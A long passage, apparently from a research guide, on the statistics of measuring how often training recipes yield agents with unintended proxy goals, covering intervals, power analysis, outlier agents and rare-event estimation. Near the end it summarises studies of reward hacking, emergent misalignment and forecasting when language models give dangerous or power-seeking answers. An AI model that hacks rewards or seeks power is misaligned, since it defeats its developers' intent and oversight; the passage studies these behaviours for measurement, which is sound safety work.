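Accidental contact compresses the scores in the simplified maze into a range from about 0.2 to 0.8. This brings the groups closer together and adds random variation to each agent's result, but it doesn't create or remove peaks in the true scores. Without accidental contact, agents that always head for the same object would score exactly 0 or 1 in every test, but with 10 episodes their observed scores vary around 0.2 or 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.13.

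The compression also makes the τ² > 2 rule fail. Scores between 0.2 and 0.8 have log odds between −1.39 and 1.39, whose variance can't exceed 1.92. A researcher who applied the rule to the raw log odds would never find two peaks, even if half of the agents scored 0.2 and half scored 0.8. The model has to include the baseline, for example as θ = 0.2 + 0.6/(1 + e^−u).

Incompetent agents can hide a split between two groups or make one group look like two. Agents that wander at random score about 0.5 if both objects are equally easy to hit, so they fill the gap between groups at 0.2 and 0.8. If all the competent agents score 0.8, the wanderers form a second peak at 0.5 that doesn't reflect a second goal. Plotting each agent's preference against its result on a capability check usually reveals both problems. A tester who leaves out the incompetent agents should report how many there were, since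 the adoption rate then describes only the competent ones.

Pooling different recipes has similar effects. If one recipe produces scores around 0.3 and another around 0.7, the combined plot may have two peaks even though neither recipe produces two kinds of agent. A change in hyperparameters or software halfway through an experiment could also create two peaks without anyone noticing. Pooling many recipes can also hide a real gap between peaks. Each recipe therefore needs its own plot and test.

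### The shape of the maze results

Chance adds little noise to the scatter plots that Ramanauskas and Şimşek published, so the number of agents is the main limit on what the plots can show. Without a test for two peaks, their descriptions don't settle whether there are distinct kinds of agent or a continuum. The agents split roughly evenly between preferring the red line and preferring the green line, and many of the preferences are weak. This could mean that there are three groups, which rely on the red channel, the green channel or both. It could equally mean that each agent weighs the channels in its own proportions, so that preferences are graded and the split only describes which side of 0.5 the agents fall on.

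Loss of competence among the agents that preferred the red line could pull their scores towards 0.5 and blur one peak more than the other, which complicates this comparison. A useful analysis would start with the agents that remained competent, compare a single beta-binomial with mixtures of two and three, and include the 20% baseline.

It would also need to specify in advance which test matters. The 100 agents trained on black backgrounds faced 14 pairs of objects. With a 5% false alarm rate for each pair, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 51% if the results were independent. The dip test would have more power on the 512 agents trained on white lines, where in the ideal case it could detect a group of about 22 agents, or 4%. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran clustering tools on these agents' results, but they were looking for unusual individuals.

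Comparing the same agents' scores on two tests could distinguish two kinds of agent from a continuum better than the distribution of scores on either test alone. If the agents fall into a red-channel group and a green-channel group and are otherwise alike, one score should predict the other only because it indicates which group an agent belongs to. The two scores should then be unrelated among agents that clearly prefer green. If reliance on the channels is graded, the agents in this subset that prefer green most strongly should also have the strongest preference for the gem over the red line. The published regression pools all 100 agents, so it does not show whether the scores are related among only the agents that prefer green, or only those that prefer red.

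## How many training runs are needed

Each training run samples one agent from the population that a recipe could produce. The number of runs therefore limits what an experiment can establish about the recipe, even if every agent plays thousands of test episodes. Estimating an adoption rate to within 10 percentage points can take about a hundred runs, and comparing two recipes can take twice as many.

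### One run counts once

The sample size should be the number of agents, but it is easy to count episodes instead. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a student who simulates a million network packets in a single run and calculates the standard error as if n were a million. All the packets share one network layout and one seed, so the student has observed one experimental unit a million times. Krishnamachari calls this mistake pseudoreplication. One can avoid it by finding the level at which the experiment redraws its random conditions and summarizing each unit at that level with one number.

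In a study of learned goals, each training run is one sample. Its value is the agent's preference score, or a yes or no for whether the score reaches the threshold. Running more episodes makes that value more precise but doesn't increase the sample size. With five agents, the sample size is five even if their scores are known perfectly.

Ten snapshots saved during a single run count as one run, because each continues training from the one before. Agents fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with different seeds count as separate runs, but they only represent agents that start from that network.

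### Intervals for an adoption rate

Suppose a researcher trains five agents and finds that all five have the proxy goal. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion, the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share of agents. With p̂ = 1 the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if five agents had settled the matter. *Position* (2025), a paper about small evaluations of language models, points out this flaw and a related one, which is that the limits can fall outside the possible range. If two of ten agents have the proxy goal, the lower limit is −5%.

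The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids both problems. It excludes an adoption rate p only if, at that rate, counts at least as high as the observed one have a probability below 2.5%, or counts at least as low do. For five out of five, the lower limit solves p⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.478. A recipe that gives the proxy goal to 48% of its agents would still produce five out of five in one experiment in 40.

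The Wilson interval contains every rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The difference from the Wald interval is that the standard error comes from the candidate rate p, which isn't zero even when all the agents agree. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the limits

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For five out of five, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²) = 5/8.84, or 57%.

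| Agents with the proxy goal | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 9 of 30 | 14% to 46% | 17% to 48% | 15% to 49% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 39% | 22% to 40% | 21% to 40% |

The exact interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of experiments, whatever that rate is, and usually in more, which makes it wider than necessary. The Wilson interval's coverage stays close to 95% but can fall a little short. For example, if the true rate is 56%, five out of five comes up 5.5% of the time, and the Wilson interval then excludes the true rate. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval for small samples, and warns that the usual textbook rules for when the Wald interval is safe are unreliable.

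For planning, when the rate isn't close to 0 or 1, the simpler Wald formula is accurate enough. A margin of d requires about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

runs. Near an adoption rate of 50%, a margin of 10 points takes 96 runs and a margin of 5 points takes 384. Near 20%, the 10-point margin takes about 62.

Merely finding out that a second goal exists takes fewer runs, though still more than a handful. If 20% of agents have another goal, five runs all miss it with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33. Ten runs miss it 11% of the time, and it takes 14 to bring the risk below 5%. (Rates below a few percent need much larger samples and other methods.)

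These calculations assume that each agent's yes-or-no result is correct. If short tests put some agents on the wrong side of the threshold, more training runs will make the estimated rate more precise but won't correct for those mistakes.

### Comparing two recipes

Suppose a researcher hopes that a change to the training levels will cut the adoption rate from 50% to 30%. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. A common target is 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level.

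If the two recipes didn't differ, both would have a rate of about p̄ = 0.4, and the difference between their observed rates would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6/n), with n runs per recipe. The test reports a difference when the observed one exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. To get past that cutoff 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie 0.84 standard errors above it, this time using the two separate rates. Setting the true difference equal to the sum gives

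n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.3, the numerator is 3.72 and the denominator is 0.04, so n is about 93 runs per recipe, or 186 in total. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with small counts, needs about 103 per recipe. Detecting a drop from 50% to 10% takes about 20 runs per recipe, while detecting a drop from 50% to 40% takes about 390.

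Five runs per recipe are nearly useless for detecting a difference between two recipes. With so few runs, a difference is significant under Fisher's test only if the two counts differ by at least four, such as five against one or four against none. If the true rates are 50% and 30%, that happens in about 4% of experiments.

The plan should also allow for agents that fail the capability check. If a tenth of them fail, getting 93 usable agents per recipe means training about 104. Krishnamachari advises writing down the rule for excluding runs before seeing any results, and reporting how many runs it removed. Making more comparisons also requires more runs. With three recipes compared in pairs, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by three, and detecting the same difference then takes about 125 runs per recipe.

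A non-significant result doesn't establish that two recipes have the same adoption rate. If each recipe gave a rate of 40% over 93 runs, the 95% interval for the difference would still extend 14 points in either direction. For claims that two rates match, Krishnamachari advises deciding in advance the largest difference that would count as "the same", then checking whether the whole interval lies within it.

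### When the outcome is a score

A researcher can also compare the mean preference scores of two recipes without turning each agent into a yes or no. For a difference Δ between the means, the sample size for 80% power is roughly

n = 15.7 × s²/Δ²,

where s² is the variance of the measured scores within each recipe, sampling noise included. For an adoption rate, the rate itself fixes the variance at p(1 − p). For scores, the variance depends on how the agents differ, and the same difference in means can require very different numbers of runs.

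If two recipes have mean scores of 0.5 and 0.3, and the scores within each recipe have a standard deviation of 0.2, the formula gives about 16 runs per recipe. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it gives 35. If every agent scores either 0 or 1, the average variance is 0.23 and the formula gives 90. This is almost the same as the number for adoption rates, because the scores are then yes-or-no outcomes.

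A threshold loses information when agents' scores vary continuously. Suppose the scores are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a threshold of 0.5 gives adoption rates of 50% and 16% for two recipes. Detecting the difference takes about 29 runs per recipe using adoption rates, but 16 using mean scores. Which measure to use still depends on the question, since a change in the recipe can move the mean score without moving many agents across the threshold.

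### Evidence from reinforcement learning scores

Reinforcement learning researchers face a similar problem when they compare the performance of two algorithms. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) treat each run's final performance as one observation and examine two ways to compare groups of runs. Welch's t-test divides the difference between the means by its estimated standard error and allows the groups to have different variances. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed runs with replacement and tests whether the middle 95% of the resulting differences in means includes zero.

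"How Many Random Seeds?" (Colas et al., 2018) starts by comparing two sets of training runs that used the same code, with five seeds in each set. The runs were on Half-Cheetah, a benchmark in which a simulated robot learns to run. Both tests found a significant difference between the sets: Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points.

Colas and colleagues also give an example of the opposite error, missing a real difference. They compared two versions of an algorithm called DDPG, which explore by adding noise either to the actions or to the network's weights. With five seeds each, the means were 3,523 and 4,905, and the difference was not significant under Welch's test (p = 0.1). They calculated that, if the true difference was as large as the observed one, a test with five seeds would miss it 51% of the time and one with ten seeds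 19% of the time. With ten seeds they got p = 0.0037. Their miss rates are for a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. By the same formula, a two-sided test would miss the difference about 68% of the time with five seeds and 31% with ten.

Calculating the number of runs needed requires an estimate of the standard deviation, which usually comes from a small pilot study. A pilot of five runs underestimates it on average, and sometimes badly. In one case that Colas and colleagues simulated, a 40% underestimate led to a plan for 7 runs when 17 were needed. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives.

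They also measured how often the tests give false positives on real data. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested whether the groups differed. Because both groups came from the same algorithm, any difference the tests found was a false positive. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave a false positive about 10% of the time. Welch's test was closer to the intended 5% but still somewhat above it, perhaps because the distribution of scores appeared to have two peaks. They recommend choosing Welch's test over the bootstrap and setting the significance level below 5%.

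*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019), a larger follow-up, added more tests, simulated scores from distributions of several shapes, and 192 real runs of each of two algorithms. It raised the minimum sample size for the bootstrap from 20 to 50 and advised against using permutation tests, which shuffle the scores between the groups, with fewer than 10 runs. With five runs per group and normally distributed scores, the bootstrap detected a difference of one standard deviation 46% of the time, compared with 27% for Welch's test, but it also found too many differences where there were none, which can make it look more powerful than it is.

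For 80% power, Colas and colleagues suggest about 100 runs per algorithm to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, 20 for one standard deviation and 5 to 10 for two. The figure of 100 is higher than necessary because they simulated 50 runs (69% power) and 100 runs (94%) but nothing in between. The formula above gives 63 runs for the same half-standard-deviation difference.

With 20 runs per group, Welch's test detected a difference of one standard deviation 87% of the time in simulated scores with two equal peaks, about as often as in normally distributed scores. Skewed scores were a bigger problem, producing false positive rates of around 10% in some comparisons even with large samples. The Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, did much worse when one group was skewed and the other symmetric, and adding runs increased its errors.

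Most of this applies to goals, since a preference score is also one number per run. The results on skewness are especially relevant because scores are skewed when only a small minority of a recipe's agents learn the proxy goal. The seed counts do not apply, because two recipes can earn the same reward but differ in their goals. The number of runs needed to compare performance may therefore be too small, or larger than necessary, for comparing preferences.

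Small pilots are even riskier for measuring goals than for benchmark scores. If 10% of agents always go for the proxy and the rest never do, 59% of five-run pilots will contain no proxy-seeking agent, and their estimated standard deviation will be zero. However, preference scores, unlike benchmark scores, lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation across the population can't exceed 0.5. A researcher can plan for that worst case without a pilot, and detecting a difference of 0.2 then takes about 100 runs per recipe.

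### Dividing a budget between runs and episodes

Training and testing usually draw on the same computers, so every extra episode leaves slightly less for training. Let C be the cost of a run, c the cost of an episode and B the budget. With m episodes per agent, the budget pays for n = B/(C + cm) agents. The variance of their mean score, written with the intraclass correlation ρ (the share of single-episode variance due to which agent is acting), is

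(μ(1 − μ)/n) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Substituting for n gives μ(1 − μ)/B times

(C + cm)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) = Cρ + c(1 − ρ) + cρm + C(1 − ρ)/m.

Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest where its derivative, cρ − C(1 − ρ)/m², is zero. The best number of episodes per agent is therefore

m* = √((C/c)(1 − ρ)/ρ).

The budget B has dropped out, so a richer laboratory should train more agents and test each one about as much as before.

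As an example, take a run of 40 minutes, as in the simplified maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, and suppose that an episode takes one second. Then C/c = 2,400. For the split recipe, with half of its agents at 0.2 and half at 0.8, ρ = 0.36 and m* = √(2,400 × 0.64/0.36), or about 65. A budget of 100 GPU hours buys the following:

| Episodes per agent | Agents | Standard error of μ (percentage points) |
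|---|---|---|
| 10 | 149 | 2.7 |
| 65 | 146 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 2.9 |

The exact value of m hardly matters here, which helps because ρ is unknown before the experiment. It matters more when agents are nearly alike. With ρ = 0.01, m* rises to about 490, and if ρ is zero, all agents have the same score, so the whole budget should go into testing one of them. Longer training runs also justify more testing. At 40 hours per run, as in the original maze, the split recipe's m* is about 506.

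The formula minimizes only the error in μ. Sorting agents near a threshold, running capability checks or looking for separate groups may each take more episodes. The formula also assumes that every agent plays its own random levels. If all agents share the same levels, any peculiarity of those levels affects the whole sample, and adding agents doesn't average it out.

### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

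A plan for 96 runs is wasteful if the first 20 agents all behave alike. A researcher can train agents in batches, calculate the interval after each batch, and stop when it is narrow enough. Suppose each batch has ten agents and the target is a Wilson interval with a half-width of at most 10 percentage points. Training would stop after 100 agents if half of them have the proxy goal, after 40 if 4 of them have it, and after 20 if all of them do. With the Wald interval, the same rule would stop training after the first ten agents if all or none of them had the proxy goal, because the interval's width would be zero.

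This kind of stopping is fairly harmless because it favours neither a high nor a low adoption rate. However, the interval's width depends on the observed share, so training stops sooner when that share happens to be close to 0% or 100%, and the interval may then contain the true rate somewhat less than 95% of the time. Simulating the rule for a range of true rates shows how large this loss of coverage is, and setting a minimum number of runs helps to limit it.

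Adding seeds until a comparison becomes significant raises the false alarm rate above 5%. An ordinary test has a 5% rate only if it is run once, on a sample whose size doesn't depend on the result. Even if the recipes are identical, the p-value drifts up and down as data come in, so a researcher who tests after every batch and stops when p falls below 0.05 has several chances to find a false difference. For normally distributed data and equal batches, two tests raise the false alarm rate to about 8%, five to 14% and ten to 19%. With no limit on the number of batches, a false alarm is eventually certain. Testing a pilot study for significance, then extending it and testing again, counts as two tests.

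Group sequential tests let researchers look at the results repeatedly by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) presents such a test for reinforcement learning. The researcher fixes the batch size and the maximum number of looks in advance. At each look, the software repeatedly shuffles the scores between the algorithms within each batch, recalculates the difference each time, and compares the real difference with the shuffled ones. With five looks and an overall error rate of 5%, each look may use about 1%.

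Mathieu and colleagues compared two algorithms on the same Half-Cheetah benchmark, using data that Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer had published. They added runs in batches of four and tested for a difference after each batch, up to five times. This test had 82% power and used about 12 runs per algorithm on average, while tests with a fixed sample size needed 15 for 80% power. It uses fewer runs when the difference is clear, because a comparison that finds no difference normally continues to the maximum number of runs.

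The method does not work with very small batches. With two runs per algorithm, there are only three distinct ways to split the four scores into pairs, so no result at the first look can be statistically significant. Mathieu and colleagues recommend that the batch size times the maximum number of looks be at least 30.

In small samples, the test also guarantees its error rate only for the hypothesis that two algorithms have the same distribution of scores, which is stricter than having the same mean. In one simulation, one algorithm's scores were normally distributed, while 10% of the other's runs scored far above the rest, as would happen with a recipe that occasionally produces an agent with a strong proxy preference. The means were equal, but the test found a difference in up to 20% of trials. Those findings would be false alarms in a comparison of μ, but correct in a test of whether the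 populations differ at all.

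## Estimating the rate of a rare unintended goal

Suppose a training recipe produces an unintended goal in one run out of 500. An experiment with 100 runs would miss it 82% of the time, and an experiment that included a case would suggest a rate of at least 1%. Measuring rates this low takes thousands of runs or extra assumptions, and misclassifying agents distorts the estimate far more than it would for a common goal.

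### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed a few outlying points in their scatter plots, so they looked for outliers in a larger group. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, changing only the random seed. White is bright in all three colour channels, so an agent has more ways to detect this line than a yellow one. They tested every agent in 11 two-object variations with 1,000 levels each, and recorded its preference and mean episode length in each variation, for a total of 22 numbers per agent. They ran several clustering and outlier-detection tools on these numbers, and also sorted the agents by single measurements and by features derived from them.

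Some of the agents they picked out:

- Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.
- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one. The two colours differ only in the blue channel, which these agents seemed to ignore.
- Agent-410 and Agent-1278 had a very strong preference for the blue line. Faced with a red line and a green one, Agent-1278 lost its competence but Agent-410 did not.
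- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, and it strongly favoured purple lines.
- Agent-9510 lost much of its competence when the maze contained two white lines.

Agent-439 is the closest example of a rare unintended goal, since it competently preferred the white gem, which shares only its colour with the training target. An agent that relied on the blue channel alone would make the same choice, because it couldn't see the yellow line. This explanation is only a guess, and Agent-1278, which also behaved as if it relied on blue, did not show the same competent preference for the gem.

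The observed rate is 1/512, or about 0.2%. The exact 95% interval again allows 2.5% at each end:

1 − (1 − p)^512 = 0.025, so p = 0.005%

(1 − p)^512 + 512p(1 − p)^511 = 0.025, so p = 1.1%.

The recipe might therefore produce such an agent anywhere from once in 20,000 runs to once in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe their outliers as being "on a scale of 1 in 500", which fairly describes the sample, but the upper limit of the interval for the population is more than 200 times the lower limit. A second case would have raised the lower limit about tenfold, to 0.05%.

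### Oddities found by searching

Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the researchers decided before seeing any results to count agents that prefer a white gem to a yellow line. They were looking for any unusual behaviour, and they listed a behaviour because at least one agent showed it.

Suppose there are 100 possible odd behaviours, each with a true rate of 1 in 5,000. In 512 runs, each has about a 10% chance of appearing, so around ten will appear. Nearly all of these will appear in exactly one agent, which gives them an estimated rate of 1 in 512, about ten times their true rate. The estimates of zero for the behaviours that didn't appear would offset these overestimates, but nobody calculates a rate for behaviours they haven't seen.

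The share of agents that are odd in some way is a separate quantity. The published list contains ten of the 512 agents, or about 2%, but its length depends on how hard the researchers looked and what they counted as odd. Any large population also includes some agents with extreme measurements. If all 22 measurements followed bell curves, about 30 of the 11,264 values (22 for each agent) would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.

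One entry on the list is probably a fluke, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out. Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan. An agent with no colour preference would appear to have circular preferences like these a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes of the three comparisons are circular.

To confirm that an agent has an unusual preference, a tester should fix a criterion before collecting new data. For example, the criterion might require the agent to choose the gem in at least 70% of episodes, with a median episode length below 8 steps and fewer than 2% timeouts. The tester then runs the agent on 1,000 newly generated levels and applies the criterion once. Agent-439 would probably pass, since chance has little effect on a score over 1,000 episodes.

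A better estimate of the rate requires new runs with new seeds, counted under the same criterion and excluding the original 512 runs, which suggested the hypothesis. Passing this test would not improve the estimate, and neither would retraining with seed 439, which at best recreates the same agent. If the true rate is 1 in 512, a second batch of 512 runs has a 37% chance of containing no case, so an empty batch would not refute the original finding.

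Independent measurements can also provide evidence that an outlier is real. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, ten for each of five sizes, and flagged runs whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. The two flagged runs were also the only ones with sudden spikes in training loss, which was not used to flag them. These runs were outliers in performance, but the same kind of check would work for goals.

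### No cases at all

Many experiments will find no agent with the unintended goal. If the true rate is p, the probability of zero cases in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. After 100 runs without a case the rate could still be 3%, and after 512 it could be 0.6%. (The limit is one-sided. A two-sided exact interval allows only 2.5% at the upper end, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n.)

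The same equation gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The last two columns of the table use the cost of a run in the simplified maze and in the original one.

| True rate | Runs for a 95% chance of one case | One GPU, 40 minutes per run | One GPU, 40 hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 8 days | 1.4 years |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 42 days | 6.8 years |
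| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 83 days | 14 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2.3 years | 137 years |

With 512 runs, the chance of seeing a goal that arises once in 500 runs is 64%. Estimating its rate takes many more runs. If k runs produce the goal, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√k, so a 95% margin of error of ±50% requires an average of about 15.4 such runs, or about 7,700 runs in total.

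### False flags

So far, these calculations assume that the tester sorts every agent correctly. Let r be the true rate, s the probability that the test flags an agent that has the goal, and f the probability that it flags one that doesn't. The share of flagged agents is then

q = rs + (1 − r)f.

Suppose 0.1% of agents have the unintended goal, and a test catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other agents. Among 10,000 agents, the test would flag about 10 that have the goal and 10 that don't, so the measured rate would be about twice the true rate. If only 0.01% of agents had the goal, about ten out of eleven flagged agents would be false positives. If 30% had it, almost all flagged agents would have the goal.

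Short tests easily produce false flags. An agent with no preference chooses the proxy in at least 9 of 10 episodes about 1.1% of the time, but in at least 18 of 20 only 0.02% of the time. It is therefore efficient to screen every agent briefly and then give the flagged agents a long test on fresh levels. This removes errors due to chance, but not errors that recur in every level, such as when an agent goes for the gem because it mistakes the line for a wall. Detecting those requires a different test, for instance one that pairs the line with an invisible object to see whether the agent still avoids the line.

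If f is known, solving for r corrects the estimate:

r = (q − f)/(s − f).

But the false-flag rate f is also low, so the rule of three applies to it too. To show that f is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 agents known not to have the goal, and the test would have to flag none of them. If f is poorly known and close to q, subtracting it from q gives an estimate that is mostly error, so it is usually better to confirm each flagged agent.

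### Goals that the tests never reveal

A test can also miss agents that have the goal. If it catches only half of them (s = 0.5), the observed rate is half the true one, and the upper limit after n clean runs doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If the test never creates a situation in which the goal changes the agent's behaviour, s is zero, and no number of clean runs can set an upper limit on the rate.

Agent-439's distinctive choice appeared in one of the 11 variations, and without that variation the agent might have looked ordinary. Some of the other 511 agents may have an equally strange preference involving a ring, a larger maze or a third object, none of which was in the tests. A published rate for "unintended goals" therefore covers only the goals that the chosen tests can reveal.

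Brown and Young's object pairs are a much broader battery. They took 27,600 episodes per agent, compared with 11,000 for the white-line agents, so testing many seeds with a broad battery would be feasible. It would also produce more false flags. If each of the 276 pairs wrongly flags 0.1% of agents and the errors are independent, about 24% of ordinary agents will be flagged at least once. A broad battery is therefore more useful for finding candidates, which the tester can then confirm on fresh levels.

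### Cheaper runs and borrowed evidence

The most direct way to train more agents is to reduce the compute each run needs. For example, training 512 agents was feasible only in the simplified maze. The resulting rate applies to the original maze only if the simplification doesn't change it.

Results on language models give reason to doubt that a rate measured in a small model holds for a larger one. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds for each network size, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. As the networks grew, the share of runs that learned to handle longer numbers changed gradually. Networks with a single layer never learned to do this, however wide they were, so their rate of zero would have been a badly wrong estimate for larger networks. This was a skill rather than a goal, but a preference that depends on what a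 network can represent could behave the same way.

Zhao and colleagues also avoided complete training runs. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer of a trained language model with random weights, then continued training 80 times for each mixture of data. When 10% of the data came from a multiple-choice exam, the copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, while those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored at about chance or better. This shortcut works only if replacing the upper layers produces the same kind of variation as training from scratch. It would miss most of the variation in a goal that depends on features in the lower layers.

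A Bayesian analysis uses prior evidence about the adoption rate instead of more training runs. It expresses that evidence as a prior distribution and updates it with the observed runs. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and k of n agents have the goal, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters a + k and b + n − k. With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), 100 runs without the goal give a 95% upper limit of 2.9%, almost the same as the rule of three. With a = 1 and b = 999, which represents a belief that the rate is probably around 0.1%, the same runs give a limit of 0.27%.

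The second prior already had an upper limit of 0.30% before anyone trained an agent, which explains most of the apparent improvement. Using it instead of the uniform prior has the same effect as adding 998 clean runs. This is legitimate if somebody did those runs with a recipe that has the same rate. If the prior came from a different maze or from general optimism, the result mostly restates the prior.

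### Extrapolating from the tail

The scores of ordinary agents may indicate how common extreme agents are. Suppose that, in a population of 500 agents, 50 have log odds for the proxy above −2, 10 above −1 and 2 above 0. The number falls by a factor of five with each unit increase in log odds, so extrapolation suggests that one agent in 1,250 will have log odds above 1, or a preference score above 0.73.

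Extrapolating from ordinary agents' scores to estimate the rate of a rare goal works only if agents with that goal are at the extreme end of the same distribution. If one run in 500 learns a separate solution, its agent can score 0.95 with no agents between it and the rest, and extrapolating from the shape of the ordinary agents' scores would not predict it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used tail extrapolation to predict failures of a language model that receives far more queries in use than anyone can test beforehand. They define the elicitation probability p of a query as the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses can have a small p above zero. They convert it to a score,

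ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line, aψ + b with a negative. The threshold for the top 1/n of queries is then

ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a.

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to larger n.

For example, suppose the top 1% of 1,000 test queries have an elicitation probability p of at least 10^−6 and the top 0.1% at least 10^−4. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by one third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The straight line implies the same reduction for each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

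Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, this rose to 86%. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast how often a system prompt (standing instructions that assign the model a role) would make the model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

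These are good results for such a difficult prediction, but the paper acknowledges several limits. The forecast uses only ten scores, so it depends on which queries happened to be in the evaluation, and an evaluation may be too small to reach the extreme tail. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but real adversaries adapt. The largest forecasts covered a factor of about 1,000 because checking larger ones would have required too many resources.

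### Many queries to one model are still one run

The forecasts are for a fixed model, so they extrapolate over test episodes, not training runs. Suppose one run in 500 produces an agent that pursues the proxy in certain situations, and the other agents never do. Forecasts will correctly predict no failures for an ordinary agent and frequent failures for the rare one, but we can't estimate the 1-in-500 rate over runs from either forecast.

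Someone about to release a particular model mainly needs the forecast over queries, while someone who plans to retrain it or wants to know whether a training recipe is safe needs the rate over runs.

The same mathematics could apply to runs, with an agent's true preference score θ_i replacing each query's elicitation probability. The fit would use the ten highest scores among the 512 white-line agents. But Jones and colleagues could calculate most of their probabilities directly from the model's output, including values far below one in a million, while 1,000 episodes are too few to distinguish 10^−4 from 10^−6. In the simplified maze, accidental contact would also hide small preferences. The straight line would also have to hold across runs, which is doubtful for any outcome that splits runs into separate groups.

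*SimHack* (2026) predicts reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. It uses a few reference runs in the same environment to predict, before a new run begins, what fraction of the model's attempts will involve hacking at each step of training. The paper argues that the initial model alone is not enough for this prediction, because the rest of the training recipe also matters. These predictions describe hacking within a single run, so they differ from a rate over seeds, which would be the share of repeated runs that end up hacking.

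*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) comes closer to measuring how reliably an unwanted outcome recurs. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The effect was consistent across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. That 17% is a share of models rather than runs, so it isn't the probability that retraining a given model will produce the problem. The result does suggest that this probability varies greatly between models.

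### Branching from checkpoints

Another way to save compute is to spend it on the runs that seem to be heading for the rare outcome. Multilevel splitting, which *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) traces to Kahn and Harris in 1951, breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. That paper applies it to the inputs of one trained network, but the idea carries over to training. Let S be the highest proxy preference that a run reaches at any point in training, and choose three levels, the last of which counts as having the goal:

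P(S ≥ L₃) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₃ | S ≥ L₂).

Suppose a researcher starts 100 runs and 10 of them reach L₁. The researcher makes ten copies of each of these from the checkpoint at which it passed the level, and continues each copy with new random numbers. If 10 of these 100 copies reach L₂, the researcher branches again, and if 10 of the next 100 reach L₃, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. (If agents can lose the goal again, the estimate needs one more factor for the share that still have it when training ends.)

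This takes less compute than 300 full runs, because the copies skip the training before their checkpoint. *VELOC* (2021), a paper on checkpointing software, recommends sharing early training in this way when researchers compare many variants of a network. If all the copies were independent, the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 54%, and it would take about 3,400 ordinary runs to get the same precision. But copies of one parent resemble each other, which reduces the advantage. For example, if a parent was already certain to acquire the goal, its ten copies give no more information than one.

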